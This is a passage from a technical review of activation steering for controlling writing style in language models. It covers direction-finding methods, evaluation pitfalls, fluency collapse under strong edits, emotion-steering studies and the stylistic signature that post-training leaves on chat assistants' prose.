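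Ablating a random direction is a weaker control than it looks, because ablation removes only the state's component along the direction. A state of length 12.1 in 8,192 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.13 along a random direction, while its component along the derailing direction could be many times larger. A fairer control would subtract as much along the random direction as the real ablation removed along the derailing one. Adding vectors of equal length changes the state by equal amounts, but the study reports no random control for the addition experiment.

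The design also falls short on the fifth test, because the same panel of judges supplied the labels for computing the direction and scored the edited responses. This probably matters little for derailing, since a request for clarification is easy to recognise. It would matter much more for ornateness, because the judges could mistake long sentences for ornate ones. The direction would then represent sentence length, and the ornateness scores would still rise.

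Exchanging the halves also gave two estimates of the direction from each method. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the difference of means, but only 0.29 for ridge regression. Given one new request that led to derailing and one that did not, the directions from both methods ranked the pair correctly about 93% of the time. With only 50 examples, good classification is weak evidence that a direction is the right one. The study did not edit the model with the ridge direction, which might have worked just as well.

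The agreement between halves does not show what the direction represents. A probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the responses, predicted derailing with 72% accuracy (chance was 50%), compared with 87% for the 70B model. The requests that led to derailing were apparently more ambiguous, and both halves would share that difference. The direction might represent ambiguity in the request, which leads the model to ask questions. Whether or not it does, the edits show that the direction affects the model's behavior.

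### Neurons that respond to a style without producing it

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) ran GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on GPT-4's imitations of it. The study ranked 32,768 neurons, which are single entries in the vectors inside the feed-forward blocks, by how differently they responded to the two sets of texts. Most of the top neurons were more active on Melville. Silencing 50 of them in layer 21 raised the style score by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997, although one would expect it to make the model's prose less literary. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose need not help to produce it.

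That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the score is crude. It combines the share of short words, the length of sentences and the density of commas, so a meaningless string of short words and commas would do well on it. The scores also come from only three prompts, all based on *Bartleby*. The paper's sample of unedited output continues the story's opening almost word for word, so GPT-2 had probably memorised it. An edit could therefore raise the model's score for writing like Melville even if it stopped the model from quoting him.

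The results are also erratic. Silencing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, two made no difference, five lowered it by 8.0% and ten raised it by 10.8%. When Enkhbayar silenced neurons in several layers at once, the score fell by 1.8% to 20.7%. In a separate experiment, Enkhbayar multiplied the activity of neurons that respond more strongly to Melville's writing by 2.5. This also increased short words, sentence length and commas, all of which count as improvements in the silencing experiment.

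If silencing and amplifying such neurons both raise the score, many kinds of disturbance may raise it. Silencing 50 randomly chosen neurons would test this, but the paper reports no such control. It also gives the largest difference between the two sets of texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another, so it is hard to know which neurons the experiments silenced.

There is better evidence for the gap between detecting and controlling in Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, the benchmark mentioned earlier. They computed directions for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and tested each direction both ways:

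| Method | Detecting the concept (chance is 0.5) | Producing it (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high as the probe when the researchers added each one to the residual stream. Asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than adding either direction. These gaps may differ for styles.

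How researchers choose a direction also affects its score. In AxBench, features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 for producing a concept, compared with 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that such features come close to LoRA when researchers use labelled examples to choose them.

### Ways to measure the style

Every measure of style responds to other things as well. The most common problems are length, copied wording and topic:

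| Measure | Length | Copied wording | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and grammar counts | Rates are unstable in short texts | A copied passage has exactly the right counts | Technical subjects bring longer words |
| Trained classifier | It can learn length if one class has longer texts | A few marker words, such as "thou", may be enough | It can learn subject if the classes differ in subject |
| Style embedding | Short texts give it little to work with | Phrases from the author's samples raise the similarity | Authors return to the same subjects, so topic can pass for style |
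| LLM judge | It may prefer longer answers | It may credit famous phrases, or the name of the style | It may find a sunset poetic however plainly the text describes it |
| Human raters | They may skim long texts | They may take an unfamiliar quotation for good imitation | They may associate a subject with an author |

Counts are the easiest measure to interpret, since anyone can see why a score rose. They suit styles made up of countable habits, such as short sentences or frequent semicolons, but they don't measure irony, and a count of emotion words doesn't show whether the tone is emotional.

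Classifiers and style embeddings can pick up combinations of features that nobody thought to count, but it is harder to tell what they respond to. Wu and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts detected their concepts almost as well as the best methods, scoring 0.914. A classifier that recognises Shakespeare with 95% accuracy may likewise rely only on a list of old words, which can be tested by giving it modern prose with a few of those words inserted. A style embedding mostly measures topic if it gives higher similarity to texts by different authors on the same subject than to texts by one author on different subjects.

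An LLM judge can assess a style from a description, but its verdict also depends on the other information in its prompt. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the judges' prompts included a note on what each request was meant to test. When the judges relabeled a sample of responses, their labels matched the originals 96.3% of the time with the same instructions, but only 86.6% of the time without the note. A judge of style should therefore not be told which texts come from the edited model or what result the researcher expects.

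Judges also agree less when the distinctions are fine. The same panel's agreement was 0.79 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on whether a response had fully, partly or not at all adopted a requested format or register. Agreement fell to 0.41 when the judges had to distinguish three similar ways of following an instruction to leave ethics out. Telling one essayist from another is probably closer to the second task.

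Human raters are the natural reference for how a text reads, but they disagree too. The study cites work in which humans agreed with each other at only 0.49 to 0.54 on the same scale. LLM judges can agree with humans much more closely. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the median score from three LLM judges correlated at 0.93 with human scores for 180 responses. Those scores were for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, so a study of style would need its own comparison with human scores.

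Gao and colleagues also show that testing a direction in the same format used to find it can be misleading. They computed directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". A direction towards "expected" raised the score for C, as intended. They then changed which letter stood for which answer, keeping the direction fixed. If the direction represented the meaning, the gain should have moved to the new letter for "expected". Averaged over four models, it mostly stayed with the old letter. The effect along the original letters was 4.63 under the original arrangement and 3.00 to 4.13 under the five new ones. The effect along the meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 under the new arrangements.

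Most of this came from a small part of each direction. A component with 15.4% of the squared length retained 96.3% of the effect on the letters. Directions from another set of moral judgements did follow the meaning, so the problem was not universal. But a style direction could fail in the same way. If only one of the two sets of texts used to find it has headings, and the measure counts headings, the edit will look successful even if the prose hasn't changed.

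A direction can also affect multiple-choice answers and free writing differently. Gao and colleagues retested published directions for Llama 2 and found that the refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but none on free responses. The sycophancy direction increased sycophancy only in free responses. Tests of a style direction should therefore measure the text the model writes.

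No single measure is enough, but different ones rarely fail in the same way, so it makes sense to combine a few counts chosen in advance with a judge that didn't label the contrast set and people who read a sample. Cutting all texts to the same length and searching for word sequences copied from the reference texts will catch many of the errors in the table. The test prompts should also cover subjects absent from the contrast set.

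### What averages hide

Suppose an edit raises the formality score by two points on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by one point on the rest. The average gain is one point, the same as for an edit that adds one point on every prompt. But a writer using the first edit would get less formal text on about a third of requests.

Early studies of activation addition mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured effects on individual inputs in 40 multiple-choice datasets and found that they varied widely. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these options when computing the directions. Balancing a contrast set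 therefore does not guarantee that an edit will work equally well in every format.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat. The average effect was positive, but steering moved about a third of the samples the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3 to 50% across datasets. These figures come from comparing logits rather than generated text, so random sampling can't explain them.

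When text is generated by random sampling, chance affects the change measured on each prompt. If an edit has the same true effect on every prompt, and that effect is half the standard deviation of the random variation in the measured changes, about 31% of prompts will appear to move the wrong way. Averaging 16 responses per prompt, both with and without the edit, cuts that standard deviation to a quarter. The effect is then two standard deviations, and only about 2% of prompts will appear to move the wrong way. A study of style should therefore generate several responses per prompt before it reports how many prompts an edit makes worse.

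In AxBench, the difference-of-means edit also seems to have worked unevenly across responses, failing completely on most and working tolerably on a minority. Each response's overall score is the harmonic mean of three ratings (concept, relevance and fluency), each of which is 0, 1 or 2. The score is therefore zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise. For the difference of means to average 0.239, more than three quarters of the responses must have scored zero.

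Some of this unreliability can be predicted from the training data. Braun and colleagues found that edits worked better, and on more inputs, when the differences between paired states pointed in similar directions. A high discriminability index, the measure described earlier for choosing layers, also predicted success. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours, but it measured the difference between the groups without dividing by their spread.

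The split-half check also gives some warning that an edit may be unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that directions stabilise with fewer examples for behaviours that are easy to edit. With 200 to 500 examples, directions from different samples had cosines above 0.99, so near-perfect agreement in a large sample does not prove that an edit will be reliable.

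Finally, an average applies only to the kind of prompts that went into it. Tan and colleagues found that directions usually worked less well when the system prompt or the user's instructions changed. The effect carried over best when the unedited model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is awkward for style edits, because people mostly want them to make the model write in ways it otherwise wouldn't. An edit intended for fiction under a long system prompt needs testing on fiction under that prompt, even if it has worked on short questions.

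## Keeping the edited text fluent

A strong enough edit will damage any model's writing. When Konen and colleagues pushed Alpaca-7B towards sadness at a strength of 1 and asked it for a fictional character, the model described an elderly woman with "a sadly sadly sadly" and went on repeating the word. But their Shakespeare vector produced coherent, old-fashioned prose at a strength of 1.6. The strength at which the output turned to nonsense depended on both the prompt and the style, so they found no general limit.

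The text usually gets worse well before it collapses. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), an LLM judge rated edited text separately for how clearly it expressed the target concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. As the edit got stronger, the concept rating rose while the other two fell.

### Why edits damage text

During training, a model's later layers learn to process the states that earlier layers produce from real text. A large edit can create states unlike any of these, from which the later layers may produce nonsensical output. The model also bases each new word on the words it has already written, so one odd word makes another more likely.

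*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) suggests that text may lose fluency because the edited states are unnatural, and its results fit that explanation. Its model converts its state into a code with many entries and keeps only the strongest ones, which can discard parts of an edit that don't belong in a natural state. As the edits got stronger, this model lost fluency much more slowly than an ordinary transformer. Its best score for the target concept was also higher (about 0.23 versus 0.18). But this design requires training a new model, so it doesn't help with editing an existing one.

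In most cases, nobody can calculate in advance what an edit will do to the text. The exception is an edit after the last layer, where only normalisation and the unembedding remain.

### What ablation does after the last layer

Dang and Ngo worked out this case exactly. Let $h$ be the final state, with $d$ dimensions and length $\lVert h\rVert$. Many current models normalise it by dividing it by $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$ and multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. If the matrix $G$ holds those constants and each row of $U$ is the stored vector for one token, the logits are

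$$\ell(h) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\, U G h.$$

Ablation at strength $\alpha$ changes the state to $h' = h - \alpha (h\cdot v)\,v$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\ell(h') = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h'\rVert}\left[\,U G h - \alpha (h\cdot v)\, U G v\,\right].$$

The vector $f = UGv$ has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and it is the same whatever the model is writing. The cosine between the state and the direction is $\kappa = (h\cdot v)/\lVert h\rVert$. With these two symbols, the result becomes

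$$\ell(h') = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h'\rVert}\left[\,\ell(h) - \alpha\sqrt d\,\kappa\, f\,\right].$$

Ablation therefore subtracts a fixed pattern from the logits, and the cosine determines how much. For a happiness direction, the largest entries in the pattern belong to words such as "joyful" and "delighted". The edit makes these words less likely where the cosine is positive and more likely where it is negative.

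The fraction in front multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it never changes which token is most likely. But when the model samples tokens at random, the fraction changes how often it picks the most likely ones. Fully ablating a state with a cosine of 0.6 multiplies the logits by 1.25, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8.

The same algebra works for activation addition after the last layer. Activation addition adds $\alpha\sqrt d\, f/\lVert h\rVert$ inside the brackets, so the amount added depends on the state's length but not on its cosine with the direction.

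Dang and Ngo used their formula to predict the first token that eight edited models would write, and it was right for 96.1% of prompts. It was right at least 96.3% of the time on seven of the models, but only 82.1% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Their explanation for that model concerns what it writes after the first token, so it doesn't account for the lower accuracy.

The formula does not hold at earlier layers, because later blocks still process the edited state. An edit there also changes the states that later tokens attend to. An edit after the last layer does not, because attention in the last block uses the states that enter that block. Such an edit can affect later words only by changing the words the model writes before them.

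### The component that ordinary states share

Recall that final states cluster around one shared direction, so ablating a style direction that overlaps with it also changes text without the style.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a model has to complete "She was" with one of three words: "ready", "delighted" or "weary". Its states have two dimensions, the first of which is the shared part. The average state is (7, 0) for neutral text and (16, 12) for happy text. To keep the numbers simple, let each word's logit be the dot product of its stored vector with $h/\lVert h\rVert$, omitting $\sqrt d$ and $G$. The stored vectors are (4, 0) for "ready", (2, 5) for "delighted" and (2, −5) for "weary".

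The difference of means is (9, 12), which gives the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The pattern $f$ is the dot product of each stored vector with $v$, which is 2.4 for "ready", 5.2 for "delighted" and −2.8 for "weary".

The neutral state has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$, although nothing in the text is happy. Full ablation subtracts 0.6 times the pattern from its logits of 4, 2 and 2. This leaves 2.56, −1.12 and 3.68, and multiplying by 1.25 gives the logits in the third row of the table:

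| | "ready" | "delighted" | "weary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, no edit | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Happy text, no edit | 3.2 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Either text after ablating (0.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | −1.4 | 4.6 |
| Either text after ablating (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The edit removed the difference between happy and neutral text, but it also made both gloomy. For example, it changed "She was ready" to "She was weary".

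Projecting the shared part out of the direction before using it fixes this problem. Removing the first coordinate from (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The neutral state has a cosine of zero with this direction, so the edit doesn't change it. The happy state moves from (16, 12) to (16, 0), which gives the same logits as neutral text.

In a real model, neutral states differ, so projection makes their average cosine zero but not every individual cosine. The average cosine before projection is the overlap $\omega$ times a number close to 1. Lowering the strength doesn't solve the problem, because it weakens the intended and unintended changes in the same proportion.

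The shared direction has to come from neutral texts alone. Dang and Ngo found that using the average over both groups removed the signal they wanted. The first principal component of the states is not a substitute for the shared direction, since the cosine between the two was only 0.11 to 0.22 in absolute value in the three models they checked.

They also computed directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear in all eight models. Within each model, the more an emotion's direction overlapped with the shared direction, the more projection reduced the disturbance to text with other emotions. Qwen2.5-3B's happiness direction had an overlap of 0.33. Ablating it changed the most likely next token at 31% of positions in happy stories and 37% in other stories, so it disturbed the other stories slightly more than the happy ones. After projection the figures were 15% and 13%, so the edit did much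 less harm but was still barely selective.

### When the pattern overwhelms the logits

Whether a given edit ruins the text depends on the size of the subtracted pattern compared with the differences between the model's own logits. Dang and Ngo measure this with a collapse index:

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha\sqrt d\,\lvert\kappa\rvert\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the pattern across the vocabulary and $\sigma_\ell$ is that of the unedited logits. If the index is well below 1, the edit mostly affects choices between words with similar logits. If it is around 1 or higher, the pattern can outweigh the unedited logits. Since neutral states have similar cosines with an overlapping direction, the pattern then favours the same few words at every position, and the text becomes repetitive.

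In the example, the standard deviation is 3.32 for the pattern and 0.94 for the neutral logits, so the index for neutral text is $0.6 \times 3.32 / 0.94$, or about 2.1. At half strength, the index is just over 1, and "ready" still has the higher score, 3.28 to 2.84 before the final rescaling. After projection, the index for neutral text is zero.

A researcher can calculate the index from just the recorded states and the model's output matrices, and so can reject a bad setting before generating any text. The threshold is less certain, because only one model crossed it in Dang and Ngo's main experiments.

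### Removing an emotion after the last layer

An edit may leave the text fluent because it hardly changes anything, as in Dang and Ngo's emotion experiment. For each of four emotions, they took 120 short stories that implied the emotion without naming it and contrasted them with stories about the other three, so the genre and topics matched. They then asked three models for stories on 40 new topics in which the main character felt the emotion, and ablated the emotion's direction after the last layer.

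Another model, Qwen3-8B, read each story and chose the character's strongest emotion from a list of twelve, or "neutral". On a set of labelled stories, it was right 65.6% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

At a strength of 1, the edit made the target emotion's vocabulary 17% less frequent but changed the share of stories with that emotion by only 2.9 percentage points on average. The 2.9-point average covers all three models, all four emotions and three methods: plain ablation, ablation to a reference level, and ablation along the projected direction.

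Higher strengths removed more of the emotion, but at a growing cost. These averages leave out anger:

| Strength | Plain ablation: emotion words | Plain ablation: judged emotion | Projected direction: emotion words | Projected direction: judged emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −1.1 points | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −26% | −10.6 points | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | +470% | −21.4 points | −60% | −19.2 points |

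At a strength of 3, editing with the projected direction reverses the component and doubles its size, which goes far beyond removing it. The models then used 60% fewer emotion words, but the judged emotion fell by only 19 points, and most of the stories kept their original emotion. The same edit substantially changed 53 to 62% of the answers to unrelated requests.

The 470% increase comes from Gemma 2 9B, which kept repeating emotion words under plain ablation. The formula may explain the repetition. Where the cosine is negative, ablation adds the emotion's words instead of subtracting them, and a strength of 3 triples the effect. The collapse index is proportional to the strength, so this model's index for sadness, 0.32 at a strength of 1, would be about 0.97 at 3. In the worst combination of model and emotion, 55% of the outputs collapsed, compared with 5% for the projected direction.

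A direction can miss the emotion altogether, as the one for anger did. The largest entries in its pattern were closing quotation marks after question marks and exclamation marks, because the angry characters in the training stories shouted at each other. Ablating the direction removed the dialogue, and the stories expressed anger in the narration instead. At a strength of 3, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's stories that the judge classified as angry fell only from 90% to 88%, and words for anger became more frequent.

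Dang and Ngo's explanation is that a single direction after the last layer can remove only behaviour that depends on a few tokens with large cosines. Emotion is spread over the whole story. At a strength of 1, the projected directions changed the most likely next token at only 5 to 15% of positions in emotional text. A higher strength increases this share, but it also magnifies the edit's effects on other text.

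### Adding an emotion at every layer

Human readers noticed much larger changes in a study that added emotion vectors with the same strength at every layer. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) continued the work of Konen and colleagues with a version of Llama 3 8B. They computed vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments.

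The model responded to 19 prompts, such as requests to describe a piece of art or write a letter to one's parents. For each prompt, it wrote one text for each of six emotions at each of eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Earlier trials had often produced badly degraded text above 0.35. The researchers recruited 227 native English speakers and excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously quickly. The remaining 190, ten for each prompt, read the texts in random order and rated from 0 to 7 how comprehensible each text was and how strongly it conveyed each of the six emotions.

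The next table gives the average ratings for three of the emotions, with the target emotion first and comprehensibility second:

| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

Joy rose from 2.57 to a peak of 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then dropped to 3.83. Sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.54, and surprise didn't increase. Comprehensibility fell only slightly for joy and sadness, even at the highest strengths.

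Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which left the text nearly as clear as unedited text, but the emotions were still weak. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better choice, since the rating was 3.2 points above that of the unedited text and comprehensibility was only 0.6 lower. Increasing the strength from 0.25 to 0.35 is a poor choice for disgust, because it raises the disgust rating by 0.3 points and lowers comprehensibility by 1.9.

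There were only 19 texts for each emotion and strength, so one unusually good or bad text could affect these averages. Having ten people rate each text makes its rating more reliable, but it doesn't make the sample of texts more representative. Individual raters also disagreed considerably. For the five emotions other than surprise, reliability was 0.24 to 0.43 for one person's ratings and 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten.

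An automatic classifier's emotion scores followed the average human ratings fairly well. Across the eight strengths, their correlation averaged 0.776 over the six emotions, ranging from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. These correlations measure agreement about emotion, although the paper's abstract describes them as agreement about quality. For quality, the paper reports only that human and automatic comprehensibility scores began to fall at around the same strength.

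The classifier also missed some side effects. When the researchers increased anger, readers noticed more disgust and sadness too, but the classifier's scores for most other emotions stayed level or fell.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies edited the model at different points. In Diallo and colleagues' experiment, later layers could build on the edit, which changed the events in the texts as well as the wording. Without an edit, the model described a typical 1980s family that ate spaghetti and meatballs for dinner and watched television together. With anger added at a strength of 0.2, the children wore the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones. An edit after the last layer can change the odds of the next word, but the processing in earlier layers still favors a happy story. This fits the earlier finding that adding a joy direction at a model's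 last layer worked no better than adding a random one.

The tasks were also unequal. Dang and Ngo tried to remove an emotion that the prompt explicitly requested, so the edit worked against the instruction. Diallo and colleagues mostly added emotions to prompts that didn't ask for any, so nothing opposed the edit.

A rating from 0 to 7 can show partial changes in an emotion that a single label can't. If a character's happiness falls from 6 to 4 and no other emotion is above 3, the label is still happiness because that is the strongest emotion. Some of Dang and Ngo's edits may have weakened an emotion without changing the label.

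We can't tell from these studies how much each difference contributed. Researchers could find out by ablating the same emotion at a middle layer and after the last layer, with the same prompts, and asking people to rate its intensity. For a style that runs through a whole text, the results so far support editing earlier than the last layer, but they don't show that removing such a style is impossible.

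### Choosing the strength

Choosing a steering strength starts with finding the range in which the model still writes properly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests setting an upper limit just below the point where the model clearly breaks down, with nearly all the probability going to a few tokens or the output no longer depending on the prompt. Within that range, one chooses the strength that expresses the target style most clearly while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

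The paper suggests measuring that loss by cross-entropy, which shows how badly the edited model predicts a sample of text. For a style edit, the sample should be in the target style. A model edited to be more ornate should assign a lower probability to plain prose, so a higher cross-entropy on plain prose doesn't necessarily mean its writing is worse.

The sweep should start with widely spaced values, because the useful range can be far from 1. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that in two small models, directions from a probe needed about 20 times the strength of directions from a difference of means to have a comparable effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tried 14 strengths from 0.4 to 100. The researchers divided 16 text openings into five groups, chose the best strength on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been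 used for testing. But they generated only 50 tokens each time, and repetition may not start until later, so a strength meant for editing essays should be tested on essays.

Quality does not always fall steadily as the strength of an edit increases, so it is better to look at the whole curve. In Xu and Sheng's weight edits, for example, the quality score was higher at the best strength than at a lower one. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steers a model towards seven kinds of question, sets apart all results with a fluency and format score of 4.0 or less. Four of the seven targets scored above 0.9 for matching the intended kind of question, but one reached only about 0.6. When no acceptable strength produces enough of the style, the next step is to try a better direction or a different layer.

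The same edit strength may not suit every prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that the range of strengths that worked varied in position and width between prompts as well as concepts. A request to summarise an academic paper already produces a formal tone, so an edit that makes a casual story formal may make the summary unreadable. The study excluded such prompts so that they wouldn't count as successes for the edit. A test for practical use should include them, because users will write them.

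If the variation is large, one can generate each response at several strengths, discard those that fail the quality checks, and keep the response with the lowest strength that reaches the target style. Using five strengths takes five times as much compute. Ma and colleagues' DRESS instead adjusts the strength at every token as the model writes.

### Checking the result

Compression programs replace repeated passages with short references to earlier ones, so they can detect repetitive output with little computation. Dang and Ngo count an output as collapsed if it has at least 200 bytes, roughly 35 English words, and the program zlib shrinks it to less than 20% of its original size. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to 40–60%. Longer texts compress better, so comparisons work best between passages of equal length.

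This test catches a word repeated a hundred times but misses nonsense that doesn't repeat. It can also miss a text that starts to loop after three normal paragraphs, unless the end is tested separately. A good song with a long chorus might fail the test.

A judge should therefore score the remaining texts separately for fluency and relevance. Suppose a user asks how to mend a bicycle and the edited model responds with a fluent, ornate paragraph about the sea. The paragraph deserves full marks for fluency and style, but none for relevance. The score in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* combined only expression of the concept and fluency, so it would miss this failure. Diallo and colleagues' comprehensibility ratings could also miss it, because a text can be clear but irrelevant to the prompt.

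The last check is to compare the model's free writing with and without the edit. Multiple-choice tests are a poor substitute because the answer depends only on which of a few letters has the highest logit. One of Dang and Ngo's ablations raised Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.7 points. It also substantially changed 87.5% of the model's answers to ordinary requests, meaning their text similarity to the unedited answers fell below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

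Rewritten answers aren't necessarily worse. When a judge compared the edited and unedited answers from that model, around 80% of the comparisons were ties, and the edited answers won about as often as they lost. A style edit should change the wording on some prompts but leave the answer much the same on others, such as a request for a list of ingredients. Text similarity doesn't distinguish a new phrase from a new fact, and the sentence about the family that could no longer afford clothes would have passed every test of fluency. Someone therefore also has to read pairs of answers and check that names, numbers and claims haven't changed.

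## A worked case: removing the style that post-training adds

Anand and colleagues applied most of the steps described so far to the style of chat assistants. They asked whether post-training creates or strengthens this style, and whether removing a single direction from the residual stream eliminates it. They call their method PASTA (Post-training Alignment Signature Targeted Ablation). The evidence that post-training changes the style is strong, and other studies support it. The evidence about the direction is more mixed, because removing it had a huge effect in some models and almost none in others, and the measured effect also depends on the detector.

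### Continuing the same openings

The researchers took 100 human texts of each of five kinds: college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories from Reddit and opinion pieces from the website Medium. Nearly all predate ChatGPT. A base model and its post-trained version each continued the opening of every text, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human author's own.

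They first measured how much each continuation overlaps with existing prose. Starting from each word, they looked for the longest run of words that also appears somewhere in a corpus of about 600 billion tokens, nearly all of it written before 2023. The average length of these runs, in words, is the overlap density:

| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
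| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order is the same in every row, but the human continuations lead partly because they can match their own sources in the corpus, which includes essays from the same website, Reddit posts up to 2022 and the collection of papers behind the abstracts. The base models may also have an unfair advantage over the post-trained ones, because they received more of the original to start from (75 to 100 tokens, compared with 50) and may recite parts of any of these essays they saw in training.

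Opinion pieces are the fairest test because the corpus has no close source for them. On these, overlap was only slightly higher for the base models (5.11) than for the post-trained models (4.78). The difference is clearer for long matches, with runs of ten or more words covering 8.0% of the base models' text and 4.5% of the post-trained models' text. These results support the claim that post-training moves text away from existing prose, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

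The difference was much larger on AI-text detectors. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors in the study, classed 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. Models wrote both sets of continuations, so these detectors can't be responding only to machine authorship. They were probably trained mostly on the output of chat assistants. If so, the low rates for base models mean that their text is unlike an assistant's, and it may still not read like good human prose.

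Part of this difference comes from the prompts. The base models received raw text, sometimes under a line such as "The following is a short story." The post-trained models received a chat request to write a story or essay on a given subject and to begin it with particular words. A request for an academic essay might by itself bring out an assistant's style.

To check this, the researchers gave three post-trained models the same raw text as their base models. Post-training still raised the detection rate by 50.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B. With the usual prompts, the average difference on Pangram was 89 points. The prompt format may therefore account for more than half of the effect in Qwen and almost none of it in Gemma. Raw prompts also made the post-trained models write much worse, which could have lowered their detection rates for reasons unrelated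 to style.

### The grammar of post-trained models

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary rather than relying on a detector, whose verdict doesn't show which features of a text produced it. The study split about 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, into consecutive passages of roughly 500 words. It gave six models the first passage of each text, had them write another 500 words in the same style, and compared the results with the human author's second passage. The models were two base versions of Llama 3, the post-trained versions of the same two models, and two versions of GPT-4o.

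The post-trained models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. An example is "leaving the others outside" in "She closed the door, leaving the others outside." They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as people did. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness". GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did, although machine prose is usually thought to be full of passives.

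The base versions of Llama 3 used most of these features at close to human rates, and their vocabulary was more ordinary. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and put "tapestry" in 23% of its passages. The post-trained Llama models overused "palpable" and "unease", though to a lesser degree. When the base models overused a word, it was mostly through accidental repetition. The smaller one used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it wrote the name 308 times in one passage.

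A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, could tell each model's text from human text, usually with 93 to 98% accuracy, even when the model's feature rates were closer to human ones. A simpler classifier that only added up the features reached about 75% accuracy for the base Llama models and far higher accuracy for the others. Reinhart and colleagues infer that the base models' text differs from human text partly in how features combine, rather than in how often each one occurs.

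Other research fits the idea that the noun-heavy style comes from post-training. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, a 2024 study by Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, found that human journalists used more nouns and adjectives, and fewer pronouns, than Llama, Mistral and Falcon models, which *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes were base models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found the reverse in essays by current assistants, which had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns as essays by people. The comparison is only suggestive because the genres and models differ, but the base-model result would be odd if every language model favoured nouns before post-training.

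*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models newer than those of 2024 still overuse participial clauses and nominalizations in every kind of text it covers, except for Qwen models in fiction.

None of this shows which part of post-training adds the style. Reinhart and colleagues point out that developers don't publish enough about their procedures to tell whether it comes from the example answers, the raters' preferences or the choice of tasks.

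### Finding the direction and removing it

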